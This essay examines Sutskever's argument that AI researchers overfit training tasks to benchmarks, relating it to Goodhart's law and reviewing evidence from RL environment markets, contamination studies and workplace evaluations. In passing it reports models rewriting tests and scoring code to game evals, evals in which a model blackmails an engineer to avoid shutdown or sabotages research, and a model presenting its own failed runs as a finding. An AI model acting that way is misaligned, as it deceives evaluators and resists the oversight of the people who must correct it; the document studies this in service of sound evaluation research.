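# Sutskever's argument that AI researchers overfit to benchmarks

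## What did Sutskever argue?

In late 2025 the best AI models scored very well on hard tests, but their effect on the economy lagged far behind their scores. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI who now runs the research company Safe Superintelligence, offered an explanation in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, an interview that Dwarkesh Patel released on his podcast on 25 November 2025. Sutskever suggested that AI companies want new models to look good on the tests, so they train them on tasks that resemble the tests, and the models then carry too little of what they learned over to other work. He presented this as a guess, in about seven minutes of the 90-minute interview.

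### How companies test and train a model

An eval is any test of what an AI model can do. A benchmark is a published eval with fixed tasks and scoring, which lets people compare models from different companies.

In pre-training, a model learns to predict a very large body of text. In reinforcement learning (RL), which comes later, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training reinforces the behaviour that earned higher scores. Sutskever described the simplest version of RL to Patel. The model takes thousands or even hundreds of thousands of actions or steps of thought to produce a solution. The solution is then graded, and training applies that one grade to every step. If the grade doesn't reflect some quality of the work, training doesn't directly encourage that quality.

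These attempts take place in an RL environment, which consists of the actions open to the model, the tasks, and the grader that scores the attempts. For a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI labs and at startups that build environments. They give the example of a code repository with a bug. The environment holds the code with some of its tests failing, along with the tools for editing and running it. The model edits the files, the grader runs the tests, and the attempt scores well if the tests now pass. The model tries the same task many times, because common RL algorithms learn by comparing attempts and favouring what the successful ones did. If every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds, the algorithm has no difference to learn from. Several interviewees therefore wanted tasks that a model can already solve at least 2 or 3% of the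 time.

The same repository, task and grader would work equally well as an eval. Barber and Denain liken their example to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which models try to fix bugs in real codebases. The main difference is that RL uses the score to update the model, while a benchmark only reports it. One of their interviewees thought the people best at making training tasks were probably those who create benchmarks that others actually use. Training tasks and tests could therefore end up looking alike without anyone intending it.

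### The puzzle and two explanations

Patel opened the subject by remarking that models seemed smarter than their economic impact would imply. Sutskever had raised much the same puzzle a year earlier, in a talk at NeurIPS 2024 (excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Ilya Sutskever on superintelligence*). He called language models "strangely unreliable" despite their superhuman results on evals, and said it was unclear how to reconcile the two.

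Sutskever's example in 2025 came from vibe coding, in which a person describes the software they want and a model writes it. The user asks the model to fix a bug, and it apologises and fixes it but introduces another. When the user points out the second bug, the model apologises again and brings back the first. This can continue indefinitely, and Sutskever said he was not sure how that was possible. The anecdote is about reliability, whereas Patel had asked about economic impact, which also depends on how fast businesses adopt new tools.

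Sutskever offered two possible explanations. One, which he called whimsical, is that RL may make models "a little too single-minded and narrowly focused", and so unable to do some basic things, even if it makes them more aware in other respects. On this view, RL itself causes the problem, whichever tasks a company trains on. He spent two sentences on the idea and didn't explain how RL would have this effect.

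His other explanation concerns the people who choose the tasks. He said nobody had to choose in pre-training because companies used all the data they could get. In RL, someone has to decide which kind of training a model needs for each skill, and people could build an enormous variety of environments. He had heard that all the companies have teams that produce new environments and add them to the mix. Barber and Denain, whose interviews broadly support this, report that labs build environments in-house and also buy them, often on contracts worth six or seven figures a quarter. It is harder for outsiders to see what guides the choice of tasks, and even the firms that sell environments do not always know how their customers use them.

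Sutskever thought that people sometimes "take inspiration from the evals". A team wants its model to do well on release day and asks which RL training would help. If everyone will look at the model's score on a bug-fixing benchmark, the team might order thousands of bug-fixing tasks, each graded by tests, and the model would become very good at making failing tests pass. The team hasn't cheated, and the training data may not contain any questions from the benchmark. But benchmarks typically test a model on a single request, as Barber and Denain note, and the loop with the two bugs takes several. A team that chose its training tasks to match the benchmarks could easily leave out that kind of exchange.

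This would do little harm if models generalised well, applying what they learned on some tasks to different ones. Practice on benchmark-style bugs would then make a model a better programmer in general, and its score would be a fair guide to its usefulness. So Sutskever needs a second premise, that the generalisation of current models is "inadequate". Poor generalisation alone doesn't explain the puzzle either, because a model that generalised badly should also do badly on the evals if its makers had chosen its training tasks without considering them. Together, the two premises explain the pattern that puzzled him, of high scores on the tests and weaker work on whatever the tests leave out. If a coding benchmark is treated as a sample of programming work in general, this pattern is overfitting, which means doing well on the cases a model was tuned to and worse on new cases of the same kind.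 Sutskever did not use the word "overfitting" when he set out the argument.

Later in the interview, he returned to generalisation and called it the most fundamental problem. He told Patel that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", which he thought was obvious. A teenager, for example, learns to drive after about ten hours of practice. Sutskever granted that evolution may explain much of this, since our ancestors needed to see and move well. But people also learn mathematics and coding reliably, and evolution can hardly have prepared them for those, so he concluded that people may simply have a better way of learning. His argument rests on everyday observation rather than experiments. He also said that he had ideas about the missing principle but could not discuss them freely. His company is researching this problem, so he has a stake in the premise as well as expertise.

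Sutskever hedged nearly every step of the argument. He thought that people borrow from the evals inadvertently. He had left OpenAI the year before, and what he knew of current practice at other companies was partly hearsay. He said that the borrowing "could explain a lot of what's going on", and that combined with poor generalisation it could explain much of the gap between evals and real-world performance. He added that we do not yet understand what we mean by that gap.

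Sutskever also made bolder forecasts, which someone could reject while accepting his account of the test scores. He expected current methods to "go some distance and then peter out", and he predicted that a system that learns as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away. In *OpenAI Co-Founder Sutskever Joins the Skeptics*, an article for the technology publication The Information, Palazzolo counted him among the researchers who doubt that RL can make AI as good as human experts. Yet Sutskever also told Patel that AI would spread through the economy and that people would feel its impact very strongly.

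### Patel's line about reward hacking

Patel summed up Sutskever's explanation by replying, approvingly, that "the real reward hacking is the human researchers", by which he meant researchers who focus too much on evals. Sutskever neither took up the phrase nor objected to it. Some later accounts wrongly attribute the line to him. TeamDay's *Ilya Sutskever on Why Models Still Can't Generalize Like Humans*, for instance, prints a version of it in quotation marks as part of Sutskever's own explanation.

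Reward hacking usually refers to a model getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the intended task. NIST, the US government's standards institute, says developers have to guard against it when they design tasks for RL. In the bug-fixing environment, a model might rewrite the tests so that they pass, or look up the eventual fix in the repository's later history. NIST reports that evaluators saw models modify tests and scoring code during evals, and that users of SWE-bench Verified found agents searching a repository's history for information about its future state.

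Patel put the researchers in the model's place. Their reward is a good set of scores on release day, the intended task is to build a useful model, and the shortcut is to train on tasks that look like the evals. (This is close to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it.)

The comparison is loose in one respect, because a model that rewrites the tests has not fixed the bug, while a model that practised on thousands of bugs and then does well on a bug-fixing benchmark has fixed the bugs it was given. Its ability as a programmer still can't be inferred from its score. The researchers need not intend any of this, but the comparison holds on that point. When NIST discusses cheating on evals, it sets aside what the model understood or should have understood. A solution that the evaluator did not intend can spoil the measurement either way.

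### The two students

Sutskever built an analogy on coding competitions, which Patel had mentioned. One student decides to become the best competitive programmer and practises for 10,000 hours, solving all the problems, memorising the proof techniques and learning to implement every algorithm quickly and correctly. This student ends up among the best. Another student thinks competitive programming is cool, practises for perhaps 100 hours, and also does really well. Sutskever asked which would have the better career. Patel picked the second student, and Sutskever agreed.

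Sutskever said models are like the student who practiced competitive programming for 10,000 hours, "but even more". In his account, companies collect every competitive programming problem, generate variations, and train models on all of them. He meant the analogy to make the models' failure less surprising, since skill gained from that much preparation for one activity may not carry over to others.

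I find that a reader can take two different claims from this story, and only one of them follows.

In the story, a fine result after 100 hours of practice gives an employer better evidence of general ability than the same result after 10,000 hours, which practice alone could explain. The story does not show that the practice did any harm. The student who practised more may be as good at the rest of the job as they would have been without the extra practice. If models are like that, training towards the evals makes their scores misleading without making the models worse, apart from using effort that companies could have spent elsewhere.

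Patel noticed that the students differ in more than their hours of practice, and asked what the student with 100 hours had been doing beforehand. Sutskever answered that such people have the "it" factor, and that he had known one as an undergraduate. That answer does not explain why they generalise well. Patel then wondered whether pre-training already gives the model something like the 10,000 hours of practice, since the material is somewhere in the text. In that case, models might not generalise any better from pre-training than from RL. Sutskever did not settle the question. He said that pre-training's strengths are the sheer quantity of data and that nobody has to think hard about what to include, and that he did not think it had a human counterpart.

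### Two possible remedies

Before Sutskever mentioned the students, Patel had drawn two lessons from the argument. One was to widen the range of environments. If superhuman results in coding competitions do not give a model taste or good judgement about how to improve a codebase, companies should also train and test it on other tasks, such as building a good application.

Companies are spending heavily on this. Barber and Denain found strong growth in environments for office work, such as filing expense reports or updating customer records. Their interviewees mostly put the price of a single task between $200 and $2,000. Taste is hard to buy this way because a grader has to recognise it. One researcher told them that many solutions to a coding task may pass the tests, but the tests don't show which ones make better engineering trade-offs.

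Patel's other lesson was to ask why mastering coding competitions doesn't make a model a more tasteful programmer. The remedy would then be a training method that lets a model learn from one environment and improve at something else. He suspected that Sutskever was hinting at this, and he seems to have been right, since Sutskever said elsewhere in the interview that a lot depends on understanding reliable generalisation. A company that trains on a wider range of environments still has to foresee each kind of work its customers will want. If its model generalised well, the company would need much less foresight, and it would matter far less whether the model's developers had taken inspiration from the evals.

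## How is this related to Goodhart's law?

Sutskever's argument applies Goodhart's law and adds a premise about learning. Companies treat eval scores as a sign of how useful a model is, but the scores become less reliable once people choose training tasks to raise them. We can't tell from the law alone how much less reliable they become, or whether the models become less useful. That depends on how people raise the scores and how far the training carries over to other work.

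The law comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s, central banks began to set targets for the money supply to control inflation. The British economist Charles Goodhart recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that each country tended to pick the measure of money with the most stable past relationship to incomes. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had picked. That July, at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney, Goodhart remarked that a pattern found in past statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He meant this as a throwaway line and based it on limited observation rather than theory.

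The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its popular wording in *'Improving ratings'*, a 1997 paper on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Goodhart also noticed that authorities who set a target often want to show they have met it, so they may change their own behaviour or tolerate manipulation by others. An AI company is in a similar position because it both trains the model and announces the scores.

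### Two loops of optimisation

A model trained with RL is the product of two optimisation loops. In the inner loop, RL optimises the model against a grader. In the outer loop, researchers choose the tasks and graders, train a model, look at its eval scores, and adjust their choices for the next model. This outer loop optimises the training against the evals.

Goodhart's law can apply to either loop. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) covers the inner loop when the grader is itself a trained model. If informative answers tend to be both long and good, the grader may learn to reward length, and training against it then produces longer answers that are no better. According to the paper, the models of its day were unlikely to manipulate a grader actively, but more capable ones might. Evaluators have since caught models rewriting tests and the code used for scoring, as the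 previous section described.

A company could fix all of this and still have a problem in the outer loop. If it ordered so many bug-fixing tasks because a famous benchmark consists of them, the benchmark score would overstate how good the model is at programming, even with a flawless grader. Patel's remark that the researchers are the real reward hackers refers to this outer loop.

### Which kind of Goodhart's law is it?

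Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe four ways a measure can diverge from a goal. They imagine a regulator who cares about a goal but can act only on a measure of it. For AI researchers, the goal is a useful model and the measure is its eval score.

Suppose a company trains twenty models on slightly different mixes of tasks and keeps the one with the highest score. The winner is probably good, but probably also lucky. Manheim and Garrabrant call this regressional Goodhart and write it as M = G + noise, where M is the measure and G the goal. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of agents, gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. If G and the noise are both normally distributed and vary equally, then on average half of the winner's lead over the typical model is noise. Every imperfect measure has this problem,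 but it is usually mild because the top scorer is still the best bet. But *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if very large errors are common enough (technically, if the noise has a power-law tail that is thicker than the goal's), a higher score goes with a worse result among the top scorers.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes a measure outside the range in which people observed its relationship with the goal. A coding benchmark may have tracked programming ability quite well among models not trained for it. A model trained on thousands of similar tasks is outside that range, so the relationship may not hold for it.

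This fits Sutskever's account better than luck does, but causal Goodhart fits better still. In the regressional and extremal variants, someone only selects among the available options. In the causal variant, the regulator intervenes and changes what the measure depends on. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of students who take two tests with correlated results. If a teacher trains them in test-taking, the two sets of scores will probably correlate less than before, so one score becomes a poorer guide to the other, though the students may be no worse off. A company that builds training tasks to resemble a benchmark is much like this teacher, with the benchmark as one test and everyday programming as the other.

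Adversarial Goodhart requires an agent whose goals differ from the regulator's. Whether it applies here depends on who uses the benchmark. If a research team uses it to judge its own progress, the team is the regulator and has misled itself. If customers or executives use it to judge the team, the team is an agent responding to an incentive. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after a possibly apocryphal story in which the authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. The team Sutskever describes, which wants good scores on release day, could be in both situations.

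### Why nobody needs to cheat

The definition of the adversarial variant requires only a difference in goals, not hostility. The other variants don't require even that, since a well-meaning team can select a model that scored well by luck, or fail to foresee how its training will affect a benchmark.

In 1991 the economists Holmström and Milgrom showed that people with several tasks shift their effort towards the ones that are easier to measure. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies this result to AI models. In its setup, good work has many qualities, the evaluation covers only some of them, and effort is limited. Suppose a quality deserves weight w, the evaluation rewards it with weight r, and the evaluation drives a share λ of behaviour. The quality gets an effective weight of λr + (1 − λ)w if the evaluation covers it, but only (1 − λ)w if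 it doesn't. Uncovered qualities therefore always get the lowest weight relative to what they deserve, and they tend to get too little effort even if λ is small.

Wang and Huang wrote this about models, but it also describes a research team with a fixed computing budget. Even if most of the team's decisions are about making a better model, work that the evals don't cover will tend to lose out as long as release-day scores have some influence.

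The setup assumes that each quality depends only on the effort spent on it, so practice at one thing never generalises to another. This assumption matters a great deal for Sutskever's argument.

### What happens when training carries over?

In an invented example, a company has ten units of training, which it can use on tasks that resemble the evals or on a broad range of tasks. Score and usefulness are scaled so that broad training raises both equally.

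| Ten units of training | Gain in score | Gain in usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Broad tasks | 10 | 10 |
| Eval-like tasks, little carries over | 30 | 5 |
| Eval-like tasks, more carries over | 30 | 15 |

If little carries over, a company that looks only at the score picks the eval-like tasks and gains 5 points of usefulness, when the same effort could have gained it 10. The model still improves, but anyone who treats the rise in score as an equal rise in usefulness will expect six times the actual improvement.

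Now suppose the model generalises better, so that the same eval-like training adds 15 points of usefulness. The company makes the same choice for the same reason, and this time it gets the more useful model, even though the score still overstates the gain by a factor of two. The choice is right whenever the training adds more than 10 points of usefulness.

This is why Sutskever's argument depends on poor generalisation as well as eval-inspired tasks. The example also shows that scores can exaggerate progress even when companies choose their training tasks well. Inflated scores and poor task choice are therefore separate complaints, though they are easy to confuse.

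### Four problems that look alike

When a model does better on benchmarks than in use, people often blame "gaming the benchmark". That phrase can refer to at least four different things, and a check for one can easily miss the others.

| Problem | What happens | How to look for it |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | The model exploits a flaw in the scoring, for example by rewriting the tests | Read what the model did |
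| Contamination | The training data contain the benchmark's own questions or answers | Search the data for copies |
| Training on the test task | The model practises tasks of the same kind as the benchmark's | Give every model the same practice, then compare them |
| Repeated selection | Researchers try many models on one test set and keep the best | Test the winner on new questions of the same kind |

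Contamination is the most obvious fault. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, describes pre-training small models on web text mixed with varying numbers of copies of the test questions from MATH, a mathematics benchmark. Scores rose with the number of copies, and the gains came from memorisation rather than generalisation.

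Developers can screen training data for copies of benchmark problems. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a check that compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for exact matches, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning. One group was Terminal-Bench, which tests how well models work through a computer's command line. The check is meant to catch reused or closely paraphrased problems. It isn't designed to remove a new command-line task that sets a different problem, however well that task prepares a model for the benchmark.

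Sutskever's argument is mainly about this third kind of problem, training on the test task, but the kinds overlap. If researchers try many mixes of training data and keep the one that does best on a benchmark, they are selecting repeatedly, and the mix they keep may also contain more of the benchmark's kind of task.

### An earlier study of training on the test task

The term "training on the test task" comes from *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2024), in which Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt studied the practice more than a year before Sutskever's interview. They don't regard it as malpractice. They include cases where nobody trains on the task deliberately, and note that the developers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their pre-training data through extensive trials on benchmarks.

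The study covered 56 base models, which have been through pre-training but not the later stages. It used two benchmarks that were very influential at the time: MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of multi-step math problems. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues divided the models into older and newer groups at November 2023, because around then technical reports began to mention practices such as adding question-and-answer data to pre-training. They estimated how far the newer models were ahead of older ones with the same pre-training compute. The lead averaged 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

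Next, they gave every model the same extra training, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. The older models improved far more than the newer ones, and the newer models' remaining lead was small and not statistically significant. Many models also changed rank. On GSM8K, the average model moved 7.7 places, and one moved 21.

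The newer models' lead could have vanished for other reasons, so the researchers tried to create the same kind of lead among older models. They gave the extra training to only one of two sets of copies, and that set pulled ahead by about as much as the newer models had. When both sets then got the extra training, the difference disappeared again.

They also tested whether the newer models had memorised the questions. The standard method for two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, checks which answer the model finds most likely as a continuation of the question, without showing it a list of options. The newer models had no significant lead on these, but a large lead appeared when the researchers rewrote the same questions as multiple choice. When they removed the list of options from MMLU, the lead there disappeared. Memorised answers should have helped in both formats, so it seems that the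 newer models were mostly better at answering multiple-choice questions and did not necessarily know more.

I think this is strong evidence that practice on a type of task can produce a large lead on a benchmark without any leaked questions. It is weaker evidence for the rest of Sutskever's argument. The models were base models from 2024 or earlier, trained without the RL he was discussing, and nobody measured how useful they were at anything else. Practice also teaches different things for the two benchmarks. Skill at picking from four options is of little use outside tests, but a model that has practised 600,000 mathematics examples may have learned some mathematics. The newer models' skill can still be real even though older models could catch up with little extra training.

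Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues doubt that anyone can ban the practice. They compare it to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organisers didn't forbid altitude training, and other athletes took it up. The researchers propose giving every model the same preparation before comparing scores. They acknowledge that this takes extra computing, and that it is difficult when developers have trained on private data, as companies that buy or build their own RL environments do. Equal preparation would make the comparison between models fairer, but all of the models could still disappoint their users.

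### Why reusing a test set does less harm than expected

There is good reason not to apply Goodhart's law too freely to benchmarks. Machine learning researchers have reused the same test sets for years, trying one model after another and keeping what scores best. This mostly hasn't produced models that suit the quirks of those questions, even though in theory it should have.

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) examined 120 competitions on Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate model for a given dataset. Kaggle randomly splits each test set into two parts. Competitors see their scores on the public part throughout the competition, and their scores on the private part decide the winner. If competitors had overfitted to the public part, their scores should have dropped on the private part. The study found little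 sign of this, even in a competition with more than 35,000 submissions. Among the best submissions, where overfitting should be worst, the gap between the two scores was typically under one percentage point. The few large gaps came mostly from competitions with very small test sets or a faulty split.

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) offer an explanation in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*: successful strategies are usually simple enough to describe in a few words, which leaves little room to encode the quirks of a test set. They tested this with AI agents that did machine learning research on eight datasets. One agent developed models over up to several hundred attempts, checking its scores on a validation set, which is a test set that developers use while they work. Another agent condensed the first agent's strategy into at most 32 tokens (words or parts of words). A fresh agent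 then tried to rebuild the model from that note and the training data, without access to the validation set. The rebuilt model's performance matched the original's, or came within 5% of it, in 38 of 41 cases.

If a strategy must come from a list of N possibilities fixed in advance, then with probability 1 − δ, every strategy's score on n test questions will be within √(ln(2N/δ) / 2n) of its true performance. Because N is inside a logarithm, the list can be very long before this bound becomes too loose to be useful. Bertran and colleagues also ran a version in which the agent learned only whether each attempt had beaten its previous best. The agents did as well with this feedback as with full scores. With 5,000 test questions, the bound for the agent's first model was about 2.4 percentage points. By its seventh improvement, there were about 14 million possible histories of feedback, but the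 bound had widened only to about 4.7 points.

The agents could still be made to overfit. When Bertran and colleagues gave them direct access to the validation data and told them to maximise the score by any means, 38 of 102 checkpoints scored over 10% better on that data than on fresh data. Short notes failed to reproduce any of those 38 results, as the explanation predicts.

These findings are much more reassuring about repeated selection than about training tasks that people build around a test, because both studies check models on new questions of the same kind as the old ones. A model that has practised on thousands of bug-fixing tasks should do well on new bug-fixing questions too, so this kind of check would miss weaknesses that show up in different work, such as a long exchange with a user whose requirements keep changing. Roelofs and colleagues did not study such changes in the type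 of task, but suggested that they may be a more pressing problem than the reuse of test sets. Compression offers no protection against training around a test either, because "Train on thousands of bug-fixing tasks, graded by tests" fits easily into 32 tokens.

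## Does the evidence support the argument?

The evidence supports some of Sutskever's claims better than others. There is good evidence that companies do some training on tasks that resemble evals, and that scores still overstate how well models do office work. It is much less clear whether training close to a test fails to improve other work. To find out, someone would have to train the same frontier model in two ways and compare the results, which outsiders can't do.

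### Do companies train on tasks that resemble the evals?

Barber and Denain spoke with nine people and got written answers from nine more, at frontier labs, newer labs and startups that sell environments. They quote everyone anonymously and don't say how many worked for each kind of employer, so it isn't clear how many of the 18 had seen a frontier lab choose its tasks.

One founder had seen coding environments start out as simple tasks in the style of SWE-bench Verified. Prime Intellect, which runs a public hub for environments, offers bounties for building them, and some of the environments on its list are based on prominent benchmarks. So there is a market for turning benchmarks into environments. This doesn't show whether OpenAI or Google buys them, or whether buyers use them for training or testing. But one startup employee estimated that there were perhaps 10 to 20 times as many requests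 for RL as for benchmarking.

*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis et al., 2026) argues that training runs increasingly resemble benchmarks, and cites Harbor, a leading platform for running evals that is also used for RL training. However, the paper doesn't measure the resemblance. Training tasks could be unlike any benchmark even if they share a platform.

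The clearest documented case comes from Anthropic. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company generated tens of thousands of scenarios similar in structure to its own safety evals, and trained two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on scenarios of this kind. Anthropic did this deliberately, to stop bad conduct rather than to look good on release day, but it still took inspiration from an eval in just the way Sutskever described.

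ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle benchmarks, also provides indirect evidence. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, keeps the puzzles for official scoring secret. It gives language models the grids as arrays of numbers, and its instructions mention neither ARC nor colours. Yet Gemini 3 Deep Think, a Google model, wrote in its reasoning that 3 was green and 6 was magenta, which matches ARC's colour code. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) take this as strong evidence that the model had learned from a lot of ARC data. They believe that models can now overfit even to a benchmark with secret questions, if the public puzzles are similar enough to the secret ones.

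They couldn't tell whether this happened by accident or on purpose, or how much it raised the scores. The original puzzles date from 2019, so a model could have picked up the colour code in pre-training without anyone at Google thinking about ARC. Knowing the code also isn't enough to solve a puzzle. The finding shows that the model was exposed to the benchmark, but it doesn't show that someone built RL tasks around it.

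Some of what Barber and Denain heard counts against Sutskever's argument. One founder explained the growing demand for office tasks by saying that labs care a lot about what is "valuable and what is quantifiable". Coding environments were becoming more like a programmer's workplace, with an issue tracker and an editor as well as the code. Interest was also growing in tasks where a user replies several times, the kind of exchange that went wrong in Sutskever's story of the two bugs. Some newer labs, such as the coding company Cursor, can build tasks from their own users' data, and a lab that does this is following its customers at least as much as the benchmarks.

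But the benchmarks have moved towards office work too. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a model released in autumn 2026, says the model can fill in online forms and update customer records, and supports this with a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer use. When training tasks and tests both imitate office work, an outsider can't easily tell whether the company designed the training tasks for the tests or for the work itself. The difference also matters less, because training for a test that closely resembles the work also prepares the model to do it.

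### Does training close to a test fail to carry over?

Kutasov and colleagues come closest to a direct experiment. Each of their three evals puts a model in a fictional dilemma where misconduct would help it reach its goal. The model can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down in one, sabotage research in another, and frame someone for a crime in the third. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time, averaged over the three. The researchers then trained copies of the model on different sets of example conversations and ran the evals again.

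| Added training data | Size in tokens | Misconduct on the evals |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, where the model doesn't misbehave | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, where it also explains its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same, with explanations | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma themselves | 3 million | about 1% |

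They also ran a separate automated audit, which covers a much wider range of misconduct. Training on dilemmas like those in the evals did not reduce misconduct on this audit. The advice conversations gave the best overall result, although they differ a lot from the evals because the user has the dilemma and the model only talks about it. In another experiment, training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, mixed with stories about well-behaved AIs, cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, even though this material didn't resemble the evals either.

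The released models fit this pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on the imitation dilemmas, almost never used blackmail in the eval. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have that training. The two models differ in many other ways, so the experiment with copies of one model is better evidence.

This is the pattern Sutskever described, in which the test score improves but little else does. But the same experiment counts against a strong version of his premise, that current models simply generalise badly, because the advice conversations worked so well. How far the training carried over depended on what the researchers taught, and examples that gave reasons did better than examples that only showed the right action.

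Extending this to skill would be risky. A model that blackmails an engineer in a story is already able not to, and the training changes which behaviour it produces, but a model that writes clumsy code may not be able to write anything better. Most of these experiments also trained the models to imitate written examples instead of using RL, although Kutasov and colleagues say the same scenarios had similar effects in RL.

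The closest evidence on programming skill concerns models that grade code rather than models that write it. In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models called critics to predict whether a coding agent's work would succeed. They measured real-world success by whether users merged the code and how much of it survived into the final version. Given one real-world success and one failure, critics trained only on benchmark attempts ranked the success higher 45 to 48% of the time, no better than the 50% expected from guessing.

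One likely reason is that passing the tests and satisfying a real user are different kinds of success. However, critics trained only on benchmark attempts could make results worse even when choosing between solutions on SWE-bench itself, so some of them may just have been poor graders. The real-world outcomes are also noisy, since people sometimes delete good code because their plans have changed.

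Games give more encouraging evidence about skill. Epoch AI had models play *Slay the Spire*, a strategy card game that is nearly ten years old, and then its sequel, which came out in 2026 and which the models know much less about. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GPT-6 Astra won 17% of its runs at the original's hardest setting and 35% at the sequel's hardest setting, which is easier. Top human players win an estimated 85% and 95%, respectively. The model evidently wasn't relying only on what it had read about the original, but a sequel is similar to the original, so the result shows only limited transfer of skill.

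ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize designed after its trouble with the older puzzles, is more demanding because the player enters an unfamiliar game and has to discover the goal by exploring. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%, and quotes ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, as saying that the model needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. He saw a real leap in its ability to handle new environments.

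GPT-6 Astra's score alone doesn't show whether it worked these games out from scratch or OpenAI had trained it on thousands of similar ones. If it worked them out from scratch, it generalises far better than the models Sutskever was discussing a year earlier. But OpenAI could have trained it on similar games, because ARC Prize (2025) had put preview games online before the launch, and in that case the score may be another example of training on the test task.

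### Do scores still overstate usefulness?

Epoch AI wanted to measure how useful models are separately from the effects of slow adoption, so it gave them its own staff's work and graded the results as it would an employee's. In the October 2026 round, six models attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics and planning experiments. Each model had its own workspace, roughly the context a new hire would get, and one attempt per task.

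The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements on average. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) warn that meeting 65% of the requirements doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to automation, since the missing requirements may be the hard ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit so low that 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. An employee who did that would have to redo the work, even if the rest of the report was good.

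Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met the standard for employees. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. But GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on Epoch's own work, 17 points lower than Claude Fable 5.2.

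That is a large difference for two models with nearly the same index score, but it could arise even if OpenAI did not train more closely to the benchmarks. A single index hides different strengths, so models that tie overall can easily differ on a particular employer's tasks. Lee broke down the scores of the earlier pair in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, and found that GPT-6 Astra was ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 in mathematics but behind it in software engineering.

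Another test of professional work also reversed the order. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark of 206 tasks from fields such as law, finance and chip design, though they thought it was bad at software engineering. So Epoch's result is good evidence that employers can't use the index to tell which model will do better work, but weak evidence about why.

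Benchmarks would probably overstate models' abilities even if nobody trained towards them. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed three benchmarks of office and freelance work and found the tasks well-defined and relatively self-contained. Real work often begins with finding out what someone wants. Hong and colleagues attribute the gap partly to training to the benchmark, which they compare to teaching a student to the SAT. They also attribute it to the preference for tasks that are easy to grade, which fits their finding that the models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that called for judgement.

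Individual benchmarks can fail for more ordinary reasons. In February 2026, OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified had lost its value. According to Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), OpenAI's reasons were that models had seen some of the problems in training and that many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions.

Contamination raises scores. Faulty tests lower the score of a model that fixes the bug in its own way, but they may favour a model that has memorised the original fix, because the tests were written to accept that fix. Near the top of such a benchmark, a few extra points could reflect memorisation more than skill. This can happen even if no team built RL tasks with the benchmark in mind, so the end of SWE-bench Verified shows that scores can mislead but gives little support to Sutskever's explanation.

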